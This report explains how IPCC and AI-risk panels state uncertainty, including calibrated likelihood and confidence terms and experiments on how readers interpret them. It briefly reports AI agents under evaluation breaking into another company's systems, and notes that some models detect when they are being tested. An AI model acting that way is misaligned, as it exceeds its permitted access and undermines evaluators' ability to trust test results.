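# How Consensus Assessments of AI Risk Should State and Revise Long-Range Projections

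## What are consensus risk assessments, and who writes them for climate and for AI?

A consensus assessment is a report in which a panel of experts reviews the existing research on a question and states what the panel as a whole agrees on. Governments ask for these reports when they must decide now about harms that may come in five to fifty years. For example, whether to build a coal plant or a sea wall is a decision that commits a ministry's money for decades. There are thousands of relevant studies, some of them contradict each other, and few officials have the training to understand them. A shared assessment also helps governments negotiate, because delegations that accept the same facts can spend their time on what to do about them.

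Evidence about a new danger gathers slowly, and the easiest time to act may pass before it is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed. An assessment cannot remove this dilemma and can only set out what researchers already know and how sure they are about what may follow. The wording of projections matters because a minister can easily mistake a calculation of what would happen under certain assumptions for a prediction of what will happen.

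The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has published consensus risk assessments since 1990. Two newer bodies do similar work for AI, and each has adopted only part of the IPCC's design.

### How the IPCC makes a report

The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it the same year. It has 195 member states. Its authors are scientists who volunteer their time to read and assess published research. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers the impacts of warming and how societies can adapt, and Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit emissions. Each group writes its own volume, and a shorter Synthesis Report combines their findings.

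According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, a report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The member governments, meeting as the Panel, decide whether to proceed, and they set the scope, schedule and budget. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the scientists whom the governments elect to lead the IPCC) then nominate authors. The Bureau makes the final selection, looking for a range of disciplines, a balance between men and women and between richer and poorer countries, and a mix of experienced authors and newcomers.

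IPCC authors write a first draft, giving priority to peer-reviewed papers, though they may use government and industry reports if they check the quality themselves. Experts from anywhere in the world can sign up to comment. The authors then write a second draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials and journalists will read, and both governments and experts comment on these. Each chapter has at least two Review Editors, who make sure that the authors take account of every comment, and the IPCC publishes all the comments and replies once the report is finished. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that authors within the working groups reach agreement by discussion, without voting.

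At the end, governments endorse the report in a plenary session. Delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers, which is around thirty pages long, line by line in dialogue with its authors. They only "accept" the long underlying chapters, which means that governments consider the text comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated its sentences. So the projections that newspapers report have usually been worked on by both scientists and diplomats, while the fuller reasoning and the wider range of views stay in chapters that few people read.

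The IPCC has completed six assessment reports. In its own history, the IPCC connects each of them with a step in climate policy.

| Report | Published | Connection to policy |
|---|---|---|
| First Assessment Report | 1990 | Creation of the UN climate convention |
| Second Assessment Report | 1995 | Run-up to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 |
| Third Assessment Report | 2001 | Attention to impacts and the need to adapt |
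| Fourth Assessment Report | 2007 | Groundwork for an agreement to follow Kyoto, with a focus on limiting warming to 2°C |
| Fifth Assessment Report | 2013–2014 | Scientific input to the Paris Agreement |
| Sixth Assessment Report | 2021–2023 | First global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement |

The IPCC is working on its seventh report, but governments have not agreed when to publish it. They disagree over whether all three volumes should appear in time for the second global stocktake, which ends in 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables under discussion in October 2026, with the first volume due in April or May 2028 and the last between September 2028 and July 2029. By that October, governments had failed to agree on a timetable at six meetings in a row. In early December they agreed a budget for 2027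 and put off the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). A drawback of giving governments ownership of IPCC reports is that they can also stall them, a power that neither of the AI bodies gives them.

### The two AI bodies

The International AI Safety Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present called for a common evidence base on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The British science ministry, DSIT, published an interim version in 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The second full edition followed in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India.

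More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on the draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies. The panel has one representative nominated by each of 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies). The writers decide which comments to adopt, and no government approves the text. The report makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops topics such as copyright and environmental impact that the 2025 edition covered.

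Whether the AI Safety Report counts as a consensus assessment is debatable. Bommasani, who helped write the 2026 edition, distinguishes evidence synthesis (gathering and sorting what researchers have found) from consensus formation (bringing experts to a common view through a structured process). Bommasani places the report in the first category and, writing before the UN had set up its own panel, found no established body doing the second. The report's disclaimer supports this classification, since it states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government. The report's statements therefore have the authority of a careful writing team, while an IPCC summary also has the agreement of 195 governments.

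On 26 August 2025, two years after Bletchley, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the Panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied for its 40 seats. The Secretary-General recommended 40 applicants, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026, with no more than two from any one country. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The Assembly asked for a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI that would inform policy without prescribing it, and it excluded military uses from the Panel's remit. The Panel presents its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly conference of governments.

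The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had three months to write its *Preliminary Report*. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and released the report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and say that none of them need endorse every point. The Panel plans to consult outside experts more widely after publication, whereas the IPCC does so before it publishes. On the day of release, the Panel announced that its first comprehensive report would come in 2027. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May of that year. Between yearly reports, the members may issue short thematic briefs. The first, published in September 2026, covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that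 hosts AI models.

Governments disagreed about how independent of them this panel should be. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he recalls that those countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The outcome is closer to what the richer countries wanted, because no UN body reviews or approves the findings. Oweke doubts that the panel is as independent of industry as it is of governments, since four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Members must disclose such interests.

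The two AI bodies also overlap. Bengio leads one and helps lead the other, and two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the AI Safety Report. The UN panel cites that report several times in its own, including for the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two documents should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

### Projection, forecast and scenario

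Authors of long-range statements in both fields use three words that ordinary speech treats as near synonyms.

A *projection* is a statement of what would happen if given conditions held. An IPCC projection, for instance, gives the warming that would follow by 2100 if global emissions followed a stated path. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, and writes that if this rate continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

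A *forecast* is a statement of what its author expects to happen, ideally with a date and a probability. Each year the World Meteorological Organization publishes the chance that at least one of the next five years will be more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. In AI, several systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2025, well before the dates many experts had forecast.

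A *scenario* is a description of a possible future, often with no probability attached, that helps people explore consequences. One climate scenario might have the world abandon fossil fuels by mid-century, and another might have it burn more coal than today. Bengio and colleagues describe three scenarios for AI up to 2030. Progress slows or levels off, continues at recent rates, or speeds up dramatically because AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. They call all three plausible and do not rank them in that passage.

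A scenario supplies the conditions, a model or trend line turns those conditions into a projection, and the projection becomes a forecast only when somebody judges that the conditions will hold. If emissions take a different path from the one a projection assumed, the temperature that follows does not refute the projection, though it can refute a forecast. The UN panel's sentence about software tasks is worded as a projection, but a hurried reader will probably overlook the "if" and take it as a forecast of what will happen soon.

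The IPCC uses two further terms to describe how sure its experts are. *Likelihood* is the probability of a stated outcome, which authors express with a fixed word tied to a numerical range. *Confidence* is a rating on a five-level scale of how well founded a finding is, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how much the experts agree.

### Where climate and AI differ

Methods that suit one field may fail in the other, mainly because their projections rest on different foundations. Climate modellers start from physical laws, such as the conservation of energy and the way carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, which will hold in 2100 as they do today. A projection can still go wrong if emissions take an unexpected path or the model handles clouds badly. But physics constrains the projections, and modellers can test their models against thermometer records going back to the nineteenth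 century.

AI has no comparable law that links the computing power used in a training run to the tasks the finished system can do, let alone to the harm it may cause. Researchers have only short trends. METR, a research nonprofit, published its measure of task length only in March 2025, with results for models going back to 2019. Small differences in the growth rate compound quickly. If task length doubles every seven months, it rises about 380-fold in five years; if it doubles every four months, it rises about 33,000-fold. Both rates fall within the range that the UN panel quotes, so a projection for 2031 from this measure alone should span a factor of more than eighty, even if the trend lasts.

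Statements about AI capabilities can be tested within months, whereas a 1990 projection of warming over the next forty years still cannot be fully tested in 2026. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The UN panel's members warn that AI systems now score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, which can then no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. An AI panel can thus learn early whether its forecasts are accurate, which climate scientists never could. This does not apply to rare and severe harms, because a panel cannot calibrate its judgement on catastrophes that have not happened.

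Rapid progress in AI also makes reports go out of date sooner. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, and much of that time goes into review. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. A statement like that will not stay current for six years. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* calls for faster reporting on fields such as AI, which traditional panels have not fully worked out how to provide. But yearly reports leave outside experts less time to find mistakes, and Oweke points out that the UN panel's briefs get less scrutiny than its yearly reports.

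Public agencies collect most of the temperature, ocean and satellite records that climate scientists use, and researchers elsewhere can reanalyse them. In AI, private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the companies under assessment largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so even honestly reported data may mislead. Industry reviewers of the 2026 AI Safety Report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report's writers could reject these companies' comments but could not require them to share unpublished results.

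## How does the IPCC put uncertainty into words?

IPCC authors attach words with published meanings, such as "very likely" or "medium confidence", to their main findings. This calibrated language should let an official who knows nothing about glaciers or crops see which of two claims has better support. The IPCC first defined the words in 2000 and revised the definitions in 2005 and 2010, changing what some of them mean. Authors still disagree about how the parts of the scheme fit together.

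### The guidance of 2000, 2005 and 2010

The first two IPCC reports used terms such as "probable", "possible" and "doubtful" without defining them, and used them inconsistently across chapters. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider drew up a common scheme, which the IPCC (2000) gave to the scientists writing its Third Report. They argued that if experts give no probability, readers will supply their own. Analysts who model the cost of warming, for example, need probabilities for their calculations but know less about the climate than the scientists do. Moss and Schneider therefore treated probability as a degree of belief, which new evidence can raise or lower, and gave each of five confidence levels a numerical range.

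They also warned authors against statements too vague to be wrong. One of their examples was "warming could alter biodiversity". Anyone can have medium confidence in that, because it leaves out the amount of warming and the size and direction of the change.

For the Fourth Report, the IPCC (2005) kept the five levels but changed their numbers, and it set out a separate scale for likelihood. Confidence was now the chance that a model, an analysis or a statement was correct. Likelihood was the chance that a well-defined outcome had happened or would happen. Both were probabilities, so an author who thought a claim had an 80% chance of being true could call it "likely" or give it "high confidence". Working Group I mostly used likelihood, Working Group II mixed the two scales, and Working Group III used neither, rating only the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement. The three volumes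 therefore had no common measure for comparing their findings.

In 2010, after an error about Himalayan glaciers was found in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It criticised IPCC authors for attaching "high confidence" to vague claims, which Moss and Schneider had warned against ten years earlier. It recommended that they stop using the confidence scale to assign probabilities to "ill-defined outcomes". In response, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) removed the numbers from the confidence scale.

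| Confidence level | 2000 guidance | 2005 guidance | 2010 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 95–100% | At least 9 in 10 | No number |
| High | 67–95% | About 8 in 10 | No number |
| Medium | 33–67% | About 5 in 10 | No number |
| Low | 5–33% | About 2 in 10 | No number |
| Very low | 0–5% | Less than 1 in 10 | No number |

Anyone who follows "high confidence" through successive reports is therefore comparing different measures under one name.

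The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for the Sixth Report to make it consistent with the Fifth, according to *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020). It does not appear to have issued new guidance for the Seventh Report. Outside experts reviewed the first draft of that report's physical science volume from 10 August to 2 October 2026, as scheduled (IPCC, 2026). Its authors then met in Arusha, Tanzania, in November to discuss the comments (Davies, 2026, *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3*). If the IPCC revised the scheme now, they would have to relabel findings they have already drafted.

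### The 2010 procedure

A team starts by wording its finding, which should be general enough to reflect the evidence but specific enough to mean something. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members then write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and because estimates tend to stay too close to earlier published values (anchoring).

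The team next rates the evidence for the finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way. The team also rates agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine combinations, from low agreement on limited evidence to high agreement on robust evidence.

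The team uses the grid to choose a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with the ratings for both evidence and agreement, but Mastrandrea and colleagues did not fix a level for each combination, so two teams with the same ratings may choose different levels. If agreement is low and evidence limited, the team should report those two ratings and give no confidence level. It should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern, and explain why it is reporting them.

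Whether the team can also state a likelihood depends on how much it knows. If it cannot tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, it should only explain what drives the quantity. If it knows only the direction or the order of magnitude, it can give a confidence level. If it can defend a range or the odds of a definite event, it may state a probability, which can come from measurements, model runs or expert elicitation (a structured way of collecting experts' probability judgements). It can then use one of the terms below. Seven are standard, and the team may also use the three marked with an asterisk where appropriate.

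| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | More than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

IPCC authors must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know. The phrase means a probability between 33% and 66%, which needs support like any other claim. Where the data allow, authors should give numbers instead of words, either as a narrower range such as 90–95% or as a full probability distribution.

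Two further rules matter for long-range projections. Each chapter must contain a "traceable account" of how the team judged the evidence and agreement behind each key finding, so that readers can follow the reasoning. When one finding depends on another, the team should rate them separately. For example, the team may be very sure that a certain amount of warming would melt a glacier but much less sure that the warming will happen. A single rating would not show which of the two is in doubt.

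### A worked example

In a 2019 special report on the ocean and frozen regions, part of the Sixth Report's cycle, the IPCC found that the extent of Arctic sea ice had "very likely" decreased for all months of the year between 1979 and 2018. The reasoning behind that label would run roughly as follows. The claim is specific about quantity, place, period and direction, so anyone with the data can check it. The evidence is robust because satellites measured the ice throughout the period, and agreement is high because researchers who analyse the records find the same decline. The finding therefore belongs in the strongest corner of the grid, with high or very high confidence. The measurements also support a statistical calculation, so the team can state a probability, and it chooses "very likely", the term for 90–100%.

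Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to leave out the confidence level when a finding already has a probability and confidence in it is high or very high. The printed sentence then gives only the probability, although the team judged both. A reader who does not know this rule cannot tell that a missing confidence level means confidence was at least high.

Without "very likely", the sentence would read as plain fact, and the reader would not know that the IPCC left up to a one-in-ten chance that the ice had not shrunk in every month. *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) places side by side two findings from the Fifth Report that show what the confidence level adds. The IPCC judged it very likely, with high confidence, that 1983–2012 was the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 800 years. It judged it likely, with medium confidence, that the same period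 was the warmest for 1,400 years. The likelihoods show that the probability drops from at least 90% to at least 66%. The confidence levels add that the evidence for the longer period is weaker, so a new study of past temperatures could more easily overturn that finding. From the confidence levels alone, a reader would know which claim has better support but not how probable either is.

A missing confidence level is hard to guess from the rest of the sentence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) used 8,094 Sixth Report sentences that end in a confidence level. Three college-educated people without climate expertise saw a sample of 300 with the levels hidden and chose among low, medium, high and very high. They chose correctly 36.2% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Three people are a tiny sample, but a journalist who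 drops the confidence level from an IPCC sentence probably removes most of its information about the strength of the evidence.

### How authors use the scales

Janzwood counted the uncertainty terms in three special reports from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 14 people, most of whom had helped write the two 2019 reports. The IPCC's summaries for policymakers averaged 4.3 uncertainty terms per page in the Fourth Assessment Report and about 11 in the 2019 reports. Most of the terms in the three special reports' summaries were confidence levels (79%, 94% and 98%).

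Differences between the working groups outlasted the 2010 reform. In the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms used across the chapters and had 42% of the report's authors with a Working Group I background. The count cannot show whether those authors preferred likelihood by habit or had more numerical studies to work with, although one interviewee gave the second explanation.

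More seriously, the interviews showed that authors mean different things by the same label. Some treat the two scales as interchangeable, so that "very likely" and "very high confidence" express about the same degree of trust, one based on numbers and the other on judgement. Most interviewees see likelihood as the result of a particular model or dataset, and confidence as their own judgement of whether to believe it. On the first reading, the sea ice sentence means that the authors are at least 90% sure. On the second, it means that an analysis gave a probability of at least 90%, and how much the authors trust that analysis is a separate question.

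Because of these different readings, authors handle a doubtful model in different ways. An author who treats the scales as interchangeable may soften "very likely" to "likely". One 2019 chapter instead gave a numerical result from its glacier projections "medium confidence" because the models were fairly simple, and one of the scientists who made the projections admitted that the team had not done this consistently. Part of the confusion comes from the guidance itself. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors that confidence should be high or very high before they assign a likelihood to an event. But they also say that authors may omit the confidence level only when it is that high, which implies that a likelihood may sometimes come with lower confidence. The Fifth Report's finding about 1,400 years, rated "likely" with medium confidence, is an example.

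Some errors are slips. In the 2019 report on land, authors wrote that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary" to sustain growth in food production, apparently using "likely" in its everyday sense rather than to state a probability. Interviewees blamed much of the inconsistency on lack of time and said teams sometimes added the labels at the very end of writing.

The definition of "likely" causes problems even when authors apply it correctly. It covers probabilities from 66% to 100%, including everything that counts as "very likely" or "virtually certain". A reader may assume that authors who wrote "likely" could not justify "very likely", but the definition does not imply this. The wide range also makes the word hard to test. If a panel called ten independent events "likely", its record would fit the definition whether seven or all ten happened, so nobody could use that record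 to show that the panel had been too cautious.

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) believe that the IPCC is too cautious. They counted the labels in the Fifth Report's physical science volume and found that the average confidence was medium and the average likelihood was "likely" or "unlikely". They attribute this conservative tone to the IPCC's own guidance, the complexity of the research and the political controversy around it. But average labels cannot show that IPCC authors understated what they knew. Testing that would require checking how often the findings turned out to be true, which is hard to do for "likely" because it covers such a wide range of probabilities.

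Uncertain findings also tend to be left out of the summaries. Janzwood found that low-certainty labels are fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the summaries. Authors explained that space is short and that governments ask why they should hear about things the scientists doubt. Mastrandrea and colleagues had wanted authors to report low-confidence findings where the concern was major, and encouraged teams to describe improbable outcomes with large impacts. An official who reads only the summary sees mainly what scientists are sure of, and may think the danger is better understood than it is.

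### Why confidence is not a probability

Since 2010, there has been no published rule for converting confidence levels into numbers, and there are good reasons not to invent one. The probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 100%, so a 20% chance that rainfall in a region will increase means an 80% chance that it will not. But where evidence is thin, authors can have low confidence both that rainfall will increase and that it will not. A reader who takes "low confidence" in an increase to mean a 20% chance, as the 2005 guidance invited people to do, would wrongly conclude that the authors see an 80% chance of no increase.

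Authors can also have very high confidence in a middling probability, as most people do about a coin toss. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, whose work Janzwood discusses, describes confidence as the "resilience" of a likelihood. On this view, the next study might move a probability based on a single rough model further than an identical one based on forty years of measurements, and the number alone would not show this difference.

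The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn object that many statisticians define probability as a degree of belief, so authors could express their confidence as a number. They have a point, and Moss and Schneider made a similar one in 2000. A ministry that must decide how high to build a sea wall needs odds, and if the panel gives only "medium confidence", officials will make up their own. Casey Helgeson and colleagues have proposed keeping both kinds of information by attaching the confidence level to the probability range. Authors might then have high confidence that the chance of an event is between 66% and 100%, but only medium confidence that it is between 90% and 100%. This would also remove much of the ambiguity of "likely", because readers could see how sure the authors were of the narrower range. It would make sentences longer, though, and some authors already worry that two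 labels on one finding will confuse people.

### What "agreement" measures

The agreement rating is harder to justify than the evidence rating. In 2005, the IPCC described it as the degree of consensus among experts on how to interpret the evidence. In an annex to the 2010 guidance, the co-chairs of the working groups described the same 2005 rating as the level of concurrence in the literature. Counting experts and counting papers can give different results if a few productive teams write most of the papers. Mastrandrea and colleagues list what authors should look for in evidence but give no such list for agreement. They also place the consistency of results under evidence, although consistent results are one of the main reasons why experts agree. In the doctoral thesis *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, Harris calls the division between the two ratings a "perplexing bifurcation".

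One argument against the IPCC's rating for agreement is that it counts how many experts agree, whatever their reasons. If they agree because the evidence is strong, the rating counts that evidence twice. If they agree for some other reason, perhaps because they trained together or rely on the same model, the rating raises confidence without new evidence for the finding.

The agreement rating can still add information that the amount of evidence does not. Moss and Schneider had a category called "competing explanations" for cases where there is plenty of evidence but experts disagree about what it means. A reader who learned only that the evidence was plentiful would be badly misled. The rating is most useful when agreement is low. Its value remains doubtful when agreement is high but evidence is limited, because the experts' shared opinion then has little data behind it.

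Most of the IPCC authors whom Janzwood interviewed treat the grid of evidence and agreement as a conversion table. Medium evidence with medium agreement becomes "medium confidence", and limited evidence with high agreement can too. Separate ratings of evidence and agreement would distinguish these cases, but they have almost disappeared from the summaries. They made up none of the uncertainty terms in the 2018 summary, and 1.5% and 0.5% of those in the two from 2019. A minister who reads "medium confidence" therefore cannot tell whether it is based on a fair amount of data or on a few studies that most experts believe, unless someone looks up the traceable account in the chapter.

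Even that account may not be enough for someone else to reproduce a confidence level. The preprint *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* argues that these levels often rest on expert judgement that outsiders cannot replicate. It recommends that authors assessing climate policies derive confidence levels from systematic reviews, which search for and combine studies by rules set in advance. Where such reviews exist, another team could repeat them and see whether it reached the same level.

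## Do readers understand the words as intended?

A calibrated vocabulary works only if readers understand the words as intended. Since 2009, psychologists have tested this by showing people IPCC sentences and asking what probability the authors meant. Readers tend to interpret the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, and a table of definitions elsewhere in the report barely helps. Printing the probability range beside the word helps more, though many readers still miss the intended meaning.

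### Experiments with IPCC sentences

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some of which the researchers had reworded. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to mark the probability they thought the authors intended, then the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, and another could click a button at any time to see the IPCC's table of probability words and their numerical ranges. Two other groups saw a range beside each probability word. One saw the IPCC's own range, and the other saw a narrower range within it.

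| Term | IPCC definition at the time | Median estimate without ranges in the text | Median estimate with ranges in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

For the positive words, the median reader was only slightly off, but individual readers differed widely. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. For the negative words, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" until shown the numerical ranges. Showing the ranges cut the share of estimates outside the official definitions from 53% to 41%. The table helped much less. Of the 67 volunteers who could open it, only four gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, compared with two of the 65 who had no table.

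Two features of the study's design exaggerate the distortion. Nobody can answer above 100%, so most mistakes about a word that means 90–100% will fall on the low side. The researchers also rewrote four sentences to get enough with negative words, which produced some double negatives. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves and heavy rain "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who missed the "not" would have given a high number.

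*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study that found the same pull towards 50%. It collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, with either the table or a range beside each word. In every sample, readers took the words to be less extreme than the IPCC intended. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that, on average, 27% of estimates matched the definitions with the table and 40% with the ranges. The ranges also made interpretations more alike across languages, which matters to a panel that writes for governments all over the world.

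Even so, three in five answers lay outside a range the reader had just seen. Wintle and colleagues suspect that the IPCC's overlapping definitions are partly to blame, because few people would guess that "likely" includes "very likely". Participants also saw only one end of each range, as in "greater than 90%". Wintle and colleagues cite other psychologists who found that readers stray less towards the middle when they see both ends, such as 66–100%.

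Wintle and colleagues tested how readers interpret the probability terms used by US intelligence agencies, which have official numerical ranges that do not overlap. They showed 924 people, just over half of them in Australia, eight sentences from American intelligence reports and measured how much each reader's range for a term overlapped the official one. The overlap averaged 32% for words alone, 39% when readers could click through to a table of definitions, and 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the word. Only 47% of the people given the link opened the table, and those who did looked at it for about two of the eight sentences. Ministers reading a thirty-page summary probably check the definitions no more often than these readers did.

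Michael Smithson, a co-author of the multi-country study, writes in *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I* (Shaping Tomorrow's World) that the IPCC amended its guidance in 2010 partly in response to the Illinois experiment. The new table gave both ends of each range, but the guidance did not require authors to print the range every time they used a word from the table, which Budescu urged the IPCC to do in 2016.

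### Negative wording and prior beliefs

A phrase can convey the intended probability and still mislead readers. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants on ways to describe low probabilities. In one, participants took "unlikely" and "there is a small probability" to mean much the same, about 19% and 15%. The researchers then asked people to complete a sentence about whether an area would flood. After "unlikely", 91% chose a reason why it would not, compared with 43% after "a small probability". When participants imagined a scientist on a television panel calling a 3°C rise "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 26% when the scientist spoke of "a small probability".

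Authors might hope to avoid the problem by calling the opposite outcome "likely". To test this, Juanchich and colleagues showed each of 802 people one of four statements attributed to the IPCC.

| Statement about warming of 3°C | Scientists out of 100 who would agree, by readers' average estimate | Readers who focused on the chance of it happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
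| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

"Likely not" did no better than "unlikely", and the bare numbers did as well as the positive phrase. The four statements left readers about equally concerned, so the wording mainly affected what they thought scientists believed. Wording may also affect decisions: Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier computer game in which players were less ready to evacuate an area when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability".

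These results matter most for severe harms with a low probability, because a panel that reports such a harm usually wants officials to prepare for it. The phrase "the likelihood is low" also led 86% of participants to think of reasons why the event would not happen, and it appears more often than "unlikely" in the IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science.

Readers' expectations explain part of the effect. In a further experiment with 873 people, the word "unlikely" led participants to perceive less agreement among scientists about warming in a low-emissions scenario, where projected temperatures were lower than they expected. The wording made no significant difference in a high-emissions scenario. Someone who expects a certain amount of warming may doubt that scientists agree it is unlikely.

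There is mixed evidence on whether people's beliefs affect the numbers they attach to words. The Illinois experiment found no consistent link between these numbers and attitudes to climate change. In later, larger studies of IPCC sentences, Budescu's team found that interpretations varied with political ideology and belief in climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no link between politics and readers' best estimates for intelligence sentences, though people who were better with numbers came closer to the official ranges.

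### The vocabularies of intelligence agencies

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, applies to all US intelligence agencies. It divides the scale from 1% to 99% into seven bands that meet without overlapping. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which also has seven bands but leaves small gaps between them (UK Government, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, 2025). The three systems describe the same probability as follows.

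| System | Term for 70% | Range of that term | Term for 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Likely | 66–100% | Likely |
| US (ICD 203) | Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Very likely, or highly probable |
| UK (Probability Yardstick) | Likely, or probable | About 55–75% | Highly likely |

All three call 70% "likely", but readers need to know whose report they are reading to interpret the word, because an IPCC author may use it for 95% and a British analyst for 55%. Ordinary usage is closer to the intelligence agencies' definitions. In an old CIA survey, analysts most often put "likely" at 70%, and the median reader in Illinois put it at 67% when given no ranges. An IPCC author who writes "likely" for something with an 85% chance should therefore expect many readers to think of about 70%.

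The systems also treat confidence differently. The IPCC allows likelihood and confidence in one sentence, as in "likely, with medium confidence", whereas ODNI forbids this to avoid confusion. British analysts add a separate rating of high, moderate or low, and explain what causes the uncertainty and how they might reduce it. Their rating reflects how quickly the situation is changing, which the IPCC's ratings of evidence and agreement do not directly cover. An AI panel could use a similar rating, since a finding based on good evidence may be out of date within months.

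Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, propose redefining the words to fit how people use them. In a test Budescu describes, the team derived new boundaries from American answers and applied them to British and Australian ones. About 40% of the estimates matched the new definitions, compared with 26% under the IPCC's boundaries.

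Redefining probability terms to match how readers understand them helps about as much as printing ranges, but it has drawbacks. In health research, readers put "very likely" at 84% on average, according to *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. If the IPCC lowered its 90% threshold for "very likely" to match, its authors would need another term for probabilities above 90%, and "very likely" would change its meaning between reports, as "high confidence" already has.

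### Do numbers give false precision?

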